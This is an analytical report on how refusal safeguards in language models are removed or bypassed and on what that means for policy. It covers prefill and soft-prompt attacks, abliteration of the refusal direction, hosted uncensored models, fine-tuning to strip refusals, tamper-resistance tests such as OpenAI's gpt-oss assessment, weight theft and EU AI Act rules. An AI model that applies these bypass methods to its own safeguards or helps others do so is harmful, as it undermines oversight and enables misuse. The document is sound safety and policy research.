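Some services create a more serious risk by letting customers write the opening words of a reply, for instance to set its format. A model that would normally begin with a refusal then has to continue from the customer's words. In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks of this type succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time on the ordinary Llama 3 model, compared with 12.4 per cent for plain requests. Circuit breakers reduced the attacks' success rate to 3.3 per cent. A provider could also apply its output classifier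 to the customer's opening words and the model's continuation together.

If a service accepted embedding inputs, customers could send soft prompts (vectors in place of words), and the non-surjectivity theorems would offer no reassurance. Attacks of this kind succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 9.6 per cent with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat, which is fair for a service that accepts only text. (An API that returns embeddings for use in search does not create the same risk, because the customer receives vectors and can't insert them into the chat model.)

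Fine-tuning alters the model most, because it changes the weights and can undo refusal training. The provider can screen the training data and test the finished model before the customer uses it. It can also keep running its external classifiers, which the customer's training doesn't change. An activation probe is less certain to keep working. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of one model had very similar activations, which suggests that a probe might still work after ordinary fine-tuning. However, a customer who trained the model specifically to evade the probe might succeed.

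Hosted steering, as in Goodfire's API, lets customers adjust a model's activations through the provider's own controls. The steering experiments on open models suggest that a provider could not make this safe just by blocking features with dangerous labels or removing each vector's overlap with the refusal direction. Checking the finished reply is more promising because it doesn't depend on which feature the customer changed. But testers in the Anthropic trials could send only text, so the trials did not test how well a classifier holds up against customers who can steer.

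## Observed use of open-weight models with refusal removed

A closed service's classifiers and probes only cover use of that service. Someone it turns away can switch to an open-weight model with refusal removed, and thousands of these are available online. Journalists, security companies and researchers have started counting them, but finding out what people do with them is much harder.

### Counting altered models

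Most counts of these models come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, puts the number of abliterated models there at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumber those stripped of safeguards in other ways, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

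Other counts use wider definitions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July more than 6,500 models on the site had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". A few months later, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories (pages for sharing a model's files) that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This doesn't mean the number quadrupled in a few months, because an "uncensored" model may be fine-tuned rather than ablated, and a single altered model can fill several repositories if people upload it in different formats.

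Even the largest count, 29,000, would be about 0.9 per cent of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million of them in November.

Part of the growth probably comes from free tools that automate the weight edit. For a May 2026 investigation, Financial Times journalists used one of these tools to remove refusal from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times). The tool's author claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model.

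Download counts are a poor measure of harm. Thirteen million downloads could come from far fewer than 13 million people, because one researcher may download the same model to several machines and automated systems also fetch files. Many people probably try a model once out of curiosity. But someone can also download a model once, share copies privately and use it for years, and a single download could be enough for a serious crime.

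Data on what people ask altered models to do would be more informative. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected such data for image editing with a decoy service on Hugging Face that recorded requests but produced no images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the decoy received 1,081 submissions within a week, 73 per cent of them sexual, although it wasn't labelled for adult use. People who want edited images may behave very differently from people who want an unrestricted language model, so the percentage can't be assumed to apply to language models. Researchers could use a similar decoy to estimate the share of harmful requests to hosted language models, but it would miss people who run models on their own computers.

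### What altered models will answer

In tests, models with refusal removed have complied with most or all harmful requests. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test by Alice, the AI security company Orr co-founded. Alice removed refusal from six models and gave them 110 dangerous requests, of which the models answered 96 to 100 per cent. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that two altered models from public repositories complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests for help with terrorism.

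These rates are higher than the 61 to 80 per cent that Arditi and colleagues measured in edited models without a system prompt. The tools may have improved, but the tests also used different models, requests and judges. Alice sells AI safety services and Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, so both have some interest in drawing attention to the problem. Still, high rates are unsurprising in models altered to stop refusing.

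It is less clear whether the answers are any good. In Tech Against Terrorism's later test of more than 130 models, abliteration cut the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 97 to about 3 out of 100. CBS News explains that the score reflects whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

In the same test, unaltered open and closed models scored similarly. Three in five of all the models failed, although a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject could be enough to fail. A closed model is therefore not necessarily more likely to refuse than an unaltered open one.

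### Altered models as a hosted service

The largest open models need far more computing power than most people have at home, but hosted services run altered models for their customers. One such service comes from Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that at the end of August 2026 the startup launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that it added a cheaper model in October, based on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Other companies now host altered models too.

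Abliteration says its models are for security work that other models refuse, such as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to quickly model what attackers would do. The company told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own restrictions. However, it had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarized a TechCrunch investigation.

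According to Wright, that investigation found that the service would agree to write password-stealing code and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. On its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company promises not to retain what customers send or receive. That policy is useful for a security firm working on a client's unpatched systems, but it makes misuse harder for the company to discover afterwards.

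Abliteration claims that the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. This is plausible, since Arditi and colleagues found only small losses on most tests. But Hadley points out that altered models can perform measurably worse, especially at the largest scale, so confirming the claim would require independent tests of the altered GLM-5.3.

### Defensive and other legitimate uses

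The case for models with refusal removed is strongest in computer security. A defender may have permission to break into a system, but a model usually has no way to check this. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) argue in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that safety training hinders such authorized work.

Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a July 2026 intrusion by AI agents after Claude models blocked the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The case shows that a closed service's safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it is weaker evidence that defenders need models with refusal removed. An ordinary open model may not have refused the work, and running it locally would also have avoided any filters on the hosted service.

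Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium, suggested that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. Safety researchers also use them. Anthropic removed refusal from GLM-5.3 to see what the model would do without it.

SC Media reports that some security companies told TechCrunch that altered models hosted online were useful for advanced red-teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it lets a company train the model for its own tasks and leave other refusals in place. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether sites should host altered models.

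### Evidence of criminal use

Most of the public evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended an abliteration tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that an altered model contributed to a crime. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models in its study.

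Hadley writes that the organization's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers at least 11 AI tools, and Hadley doesn't report how many cases involved altered models. Most or all of the cases could have involved ordinary chatbots instead.

Some attackers prefer to use other people's models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an operation that searched for unprotected AI services, including some connected to commercial models, and used text prompts to get past refusals. Hijacking a service also saves the attacker the cost of running a model, so the operators did not necessarily consider commercial models more capable than models altered to remove refusal.

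Criminals have also targeted people looking for uncensored models. The November scan of Hugging Face found five supposedly uncensored models that carried malware or instructions for users' coding agents to download a script. ThreatRoundup reports that the five had 2,428 downloads in total.

The lack of well-documented cases is only weak evidence that altered models cause little harm. A closed provider can examine suspicious accounts and publish what it finds, but the developer of an open model can't see how people use it on their own computers. Investigators may learn about local use only if they seize a machine or a suspect talks about it. Known cases of AI misuse will therefore tend to involve closed services, even if altered models are just as useful to criminals.

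### Takedowns

People mostly share altered models openly. After a demonstration for US lawmakers in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described the material as available on "kind of the black market". NPR's reporters pointed out in the version carried by WYSU (2026) that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. But Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, and that other people had uploaded several models advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

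The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. A security tester and a thief can use the same weight edit, so a moderator may have little evidence of the model's purpose besides its name and description. An uploader could avoid removal by choosing a less provocative name. GitHub, which hosts the tools, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

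A takedown makes a model harder to find, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded. A takedown can do more against a hosted service, because customers who do not have the weights lose access if the provider shuts it down.

### The indirect route around a closed service

None of these observations is evidence that steering results transfer to closed models. People could make just as many altered open models even if no jailbreak had ever worked on Claude or ChatGPT. Altered models do affect how much harm a closed service prevents by refusing, because a user may be able to get the same help elsewhere.

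The simplest case is substitution, in which a closed model refuses a request and the user takes it to an altered open model. Abliteration's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can often switch without rewriting their software. The closed model's safeguards have worked as intended, but the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

A user could also combine a closed model with an altered one, asking the closed model for difficult work that looks harmless and the altered model for whatever the closed one refuses. The result might be better than the altered model could produce alone. An exchange classifier like Anthropic's would have trouble detecting this because it screens only traffic on the provider's own service. Account monitoring might flag a suspicious series of requests, but it would not cover the work done with the altered model. There is much less public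 evidence of combined use than of substitution, and it would be difficult to collect because no single provider sees the whole task.

In both cases, the closed model's refusal matters most for tasks that the best altered model cannot yet do. How far open models lag behind closed ones is uncertain. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts them less than a year behind, according to WXXI News. The Financial Times gives a historical range of six to 12 months. More recent estimates are shorter. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the overall gap at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

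Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and its safeguards prevent anyone from using it. With a gap of four to seven months, an open model would have the same ability between May and August. Removing the open model's refusal might add little delay. The abliteration tool's developer claims to have altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and the hosted, modified version of GLM-5.3 appeared within weeks of the original. The closed provider's refusals would then have delayed use of the ability by roughly four to eight months, during which defenders could find and fix the weaknesses it exposes.

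The delay could be longer for someone without much money. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Hadley considers too large for home hardware. Models people can alter and run on a laptop are much smaller and generally less capable. A hosted service closes most of this gap for anyone who can pay for an account.

Models that are only months apart overall can also differ widely on particular tasks. In a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The later steps may be harder, so reaching step 17 doesn't necessarily mean that Kimi K3 has 60 per cent of the stronger models' ability. An attacker may also gain nothing from completing only half of an attack.

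The evaluators tested Kimi K3 as its developer served it, and the safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system). Removing refusal would make little difference on such a task. By contrast, Anthropic found that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards made it comply with every harmful request in one set of tests. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 72 per cent of the time, but a model that fails on a particular flaw will probably tend to fail on it again.

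Anthropic concluded that states and other groups would probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. It competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of open models, but its argument does not depend on the altered model matching Claude. Many targets run old software with known flaws, and an attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need the best model. A closed service's refusal may do little to hinder such attacks. Refusals matter more when an attacker is looking for unknown flaws, because the strongest closed models are still better at finding them and defenders have had no chance to prepare.

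## Release decisions informed by tampering tests

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to assume that some people will remove its refusals. The unaltered model's refusal rate does not measure what the model could then help those people do. OpenAI tested this risk with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further to comply and to solve biology problems, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

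*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests. It notes that developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had used how often the released version refused unsafe prompts to estimate possible harm.

### Capability without refusal

A more useful assessment measures what a model can do after someone has altered it, and how much that adds to what people can already get elsewhere:

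added capability = C(new model, altered) − C(best available model, altered)

Here C is the score on a test of some dangerous ability. Both models should be altered for a fair comparison. Suppose the new model scores 60 after alteration, and an existing open model scores 55 as released but would score 62 after the same alteration. Comparing 60 with 55 suggests that the release adds 5 points, when it adds nothing.

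A small difference alone does not make a release safe. If each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last, no single increase looks important, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

Directional ablation is a cheap first version of the test, since Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70B model below $5. If the ablated model gives dangerous help, the developer knows that attackers could get the same help once the weights are released. If it doesn't, a better-funded attacker might still succeed by training the model further, because training can teach it something new, while ablation only reveals what it can already do.

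### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. Training the model to comply with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

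They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most that people might get out of a closed model with jailbreaks. The table summarizes the biology results. The last row covers four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology.

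| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
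| SecureBio's tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model had never refused the cyber tests, so there was no refusal to remove, and its scores stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model scored zero on tests that involved breaking into simulated networks step by step. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. These results are old, and a newer model, Kimi K3, has got about halfway through a different simulated attack.

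OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI released the weights after this review.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain those models. The comparison with o3 may have understated it, because a helpful-only model answers everything, whereas users of a closed service must get past its refusals and filters. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

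### The outside review

OpenAI asked several outside groups to review its methods, including METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates frontier models. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations done and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High" capability, only partly addressed.

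OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the altered model's scores but not how close they came to blocking the release. The margin may have been thin, because METR describes o3 as close to the "High" threshold, since it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 in SecureBio's results.

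Among other requests, METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing several results for a version of its model trained only to stop refusing. Anthropic used refusal vectors for a similar purpose when it tested Claude's knowledge of biology.

For this review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change. Even with these limits, outsiders have more to examine than they do for most open releases.

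### What other developers have reported

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten widely used open models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. The models included Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Only OpenAI reported tests of tampering. Six of the ten reports mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release.

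Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish. The survey also ended too early to show what Google, Mistral, Moonshot or DeepSeek did before their 2026 releases.

In its preparedness report on Code World Model, an earlier open release, Meta said it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That reason looks weak now that free tools let non-experts remove a model's refusals without designing a training run.

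In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. Its model card, which the software company Unsloth reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, bases the risk assessment mainly on comparisons with other models. On a virology test, Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent, between two open models of similar size (33.7 and 43.5 per cent) and below the much larger Kimi K3 (48.0 per cent). Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six biology and chemistry tests in the card, though by only 1.7 points on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats.

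The card mentions no test of an altered model. This may not matter much for the six scores, since Epifantsev and colleagues found that models often answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics that they would refuse in another form. But the scores don't show what further training or web access might add. For common uses, Meta also tested Glimmer with filters on its input and output, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave those filters out.

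Meta inferred that Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because the model is weaker than the closed Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. The inference is reasonable as long as the earlier rating was for Muse Spark 1.0 without the safeguards on Meta's service.

Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a system for coding and autonomous work. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said that the model met the company's release criteria. The extra training is sensible, but only a test on altered copies can show whether it still works after modification.

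The question matters because Meta rated a closed relative, Muse Spark 1.1, as high risk before mitigations and relied on layers of safeguards to release it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the safeguards of a hosted service.

Sometimes another organization runs the missing test after the release, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open models. If developers adopted that standard, they would have such results in time to inform the release decision.

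### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, which is why steering can expose it. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data. Directional ablation only removes part of an activation, so it can't add facts the model never learned. An attacker would have to train the model on the missing material or include it in the prompt.

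*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological threats. It reports that filtering greatly reduced that knowledge and that the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update to the model's weights). The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

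The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper with the question. This is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web. Human experts search more effectively in their field than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

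OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this filtering. With refusal removed from both, they performed about equally well on biology. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may still learn most of the same material from half of a large dataset. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

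Filtering seems to work best when a developer can exclude a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues report that it does not build lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, because defending a system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one. Filtering is therefore unlikely to replace refusal in a general coding model.

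### Tamper-resistant training

Other methods train a finished model so that later changes to its weights do not easily restore the unwanted behaviour. Researchers who propose these defences often report that the defences withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

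The gap probably reflects how researchers choose their attacks. A defence can do well against the attack its designers trained it on and fail when someone changes the training settings or data. Making a model more resistant can also reduce its ordinary ability, as it did in Che and colleagues' comparison.

Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even that many steps may be a minor obstacle. Finding suitable training data might be harder, but they consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker.

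A step count also doesn't measure resistance to steering, which involves no training steps. A model could withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still stop refusing after one edit to its weights. Casper and colleagues note that most tamper-resistance research has focused on fine-tuning, and that researchers have not yet thoroughly studied attacks on internal activations alongside these defences. Developers who claim a model resists tampering should therefore report results for ablation separately.

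Better comparisons are starting to appear. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks and tests, and evaluates 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of technical safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

### Staged and withheld release

A developer that is unsure about a model can first offer it through an API. If something goes wrong, it can change or withdraw the service, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI can't do this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues report was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

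An ordinary API trial can reveal unexpected uses, but not what people will do once they can edit the model. A trial that lets customers fine-tune the model gives better evidence of that. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering fine-tuning access as a step towards open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, so that it can observe realistic misuse while it can still monitor the results. Such a trial may still miss the most careful attackers, who would have good reason to wait for the weights.

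Another option is to publish some of a model's layers and keep the rest on the developer's servers. Users then can't run the whole model alone, and the developer can still monitor requests. But users could steer the layers they hold, and the change would carry through to later layers. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Casper and colleagues say this is easy when that part is small, although most of the evidence comes from small models. Encrypting a model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has approved is even further from practical use, since existing systems handle only tens of millions of parameters.

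TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta kept its newer Muse Wonder closed, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. This policy gives defenders time to prepare before a similar capability becomes public, but whether the older model is safe to release still depends on what it can do after tampering.

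### Open siblings of closed models

When a company releases one model openly and keeps a related one closed, attackers might develop prompts on the open model and then try them on the closed one. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones.

A sibling might make a better surrogate than an unrelated model, since Angell and colleagues improved transfer by training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers. Meta did something comparable with Muse Glimmer, which it trained on the outputs of a much larger model, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). OpenAI's open and closed models are related in another way, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its latest safety methods and data at the time. A prompt that exploits a gap in that training might therefore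 also work on a closed OpenAI model from the same period.

The extra risk may still be small. An attacker can already collect answers from a closed service and train a surrogate on them, so an open sibling mainly saves effort. If Meta's extra safety training changed how Muse Spark Open refuses, prompts that jailbreak it may not work on the closed models. Filters on the closed service could also stop prompts that would otherwise transfer.

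There appears to be no published test of whether siblings make better surrogates. A developer could run one before releasing the weights. It would prepare prompts on the sibling and on an unrelated open model of similar ability, then try both sets on the closed model with its filters on and off. Reliably distinguishing a 10 per cent success rate from a 5 per cent one would take about 430 independent prompts from each source, a modest effort for a company about to make an irreversible release.

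Steering vectors are less of a concern here, even if they transfer between closely related models, because anyone able to insert one into the closed model could compute that model's refusal direction directly.

Open siblings also help safety research, because outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's approach by studying how refusal works in gpt-oss than by studying Llama or Qwen. If ablation easily removed refusal from a sibling with the same safety training, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the closed model shares the weakness, though differences in size and later training could change the result.

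### Steering and stolen weights

For a closed developer, steering by outsiders becomes a direct threat only if someone obtains the weights. One can write the expected yearly harm from theft as

p × H × (1 − s)

where p is the chance of a theft, H is the harm that thieves could do with an unrestricted model, and s is the share of that harm that the model's own refusals would still prevent. If steering reduced s from 0.5 to zero, the expected harm would double, just as if theft had become twice as likely. But if thieves could already remove most refusals by fine-tuning, so that s was only 0.05, steering would raise the expected harm by about 5 per cent.

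The smaller figure is probably more realistic for a capable thief. OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero with just further training, and a group able to steal weights from a well-defended company could probably do something similar. Steering makes a bigger difference if the thief publishes the weights, because people with little expertise could use it to remove refusal. They would still need enough computing power to run the model, unless someone hosted it for them.

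Theft also removes every safeguard outside the model, whether or not the thief uses steering. Closed developers that rely heavily on external classifiers would therefore lose more protection in a theft than one would expect from their models' refusal rates.

A 2024 report by the US research institute RAND concluded that avoiding significant gaps in the security of model weights is highly challenging and requires a comprehensive set of measures. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists the report's main elements: 38 distinct ways to attack, potential thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and five levels of security. The framework helps a developer judge which thieves it can keep out, but it doesn't measure how much steering adds to the harm if one gets in.

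RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research knowledge and identifies 44 attack methods. A company can try to isolate weights, which are digital files, but people can pass on some insights in a brief conversation. Secrecy about refusal directions would be especially hard to restore because the basic method has been public since 2024. A closed developer planning for theft should assume that the thief knows the method.

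### Publishing steering findings

Researchers who find an easier way to remove refusal have to decide how much to publish. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes open models slightly easier to jailbreak, but do not believe it substantially changes the risk of releasing weights. Their main reason is that people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

That argument holds for a skilled attacker but is less convincing for everyone else. The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face has grown tenfold since 2024, so convenience evidently matters to the people who make them. Some of them would have used fine-tuning instead, and the total number of open models also grew, so the increase does not measure how much misuse the paper caused. Other researchers might also have found the method soon afterwards, since it requires little more than subtracting two averages.

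Publication has helped defenders too, for example by giving them a known attack to use in latent adversarial training. A developer that doesn't know how easily people can remove refusal may also rely on refusal rates when deciding whether to release a model, a mistake OpenAI tried to avoid in its assessment.

Researchers who find a software flaw often report it privately to the company and wait for a fix before publishing. This works poorly for open weights, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. A delay could still help if the developer is about to release another model. For a closed, text-only service, publishing the success rate of a steering test gives users almost nothing they can use against it, while they could use a working jailbreak prompt immediately.

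Wallace and colleagues published their results and a general description of how they altered gpt-oss, but kept the altered weights private. They judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the help that high-level details would give attackers. This compromise is harder for steering researchers, because a general description of directional ablation already contains most of the method. They can still withhold ready-made tools, altered models and harmful outputs, which save an unskilled user the most work.

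## Laws, official guidance and the dispute over open weights

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to test altered copies of a model before publishing its weights. Laws could require such tests and settle who is responsible when someone else removes the safeguards. European rules come closest to doing this. Federal testing in the US is still voluntary, and much of the American debate in 2026 has been about whether to restrict open-weight models from China.

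### European duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, every provider must prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

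Open-source models get a limited exemption. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to supply the first two kinds of documentation. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company can't avoid safety testing by publishing its weights. But many open models fall below the threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes

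6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Most of the models in the published steering experiments are this size or smaller. Article 55 does not require providers to test such models for dangerous capabilities, either with their refusals intact or with them removed, unless the Commission designates them.

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, does list "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they help regulators and courts interpret the articles. This one doesn't specify a method, so it is as relevant to directional ablation as to fine-tuning.

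The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release each model.

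Under the Code, evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could. A misuser of an open-weight model can ablate the refusal direction for a few dollars, so a test that leaves refusal in place would arguably fall short. Most misusers of a text-only service can only write prompts, so evaluators need strong prompt attacks instead. The Code therefore doesn't depend on steering results transferring to closed services.

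Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. For monitoring after release, they agree to give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version. Evaluators can use it to find out what the model knows, but it is less useful for testing how easily steering removes refusal from the released version, because a helpful-only model has little refusal to remove.

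### Responsibility for a modified model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the Act, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

For the 70B model above, a third of the training compute is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Arditi and colleagues' edit costs $5 or less, which might rent a fast chip for two hours. At 10^15 operations per second, the chip would perform about 7 × 10^18 operations in that time, or roughly 1/300,000 of the threshold. A person who abliterates a model and uploads the result will therefore almost never become a provider under this test.

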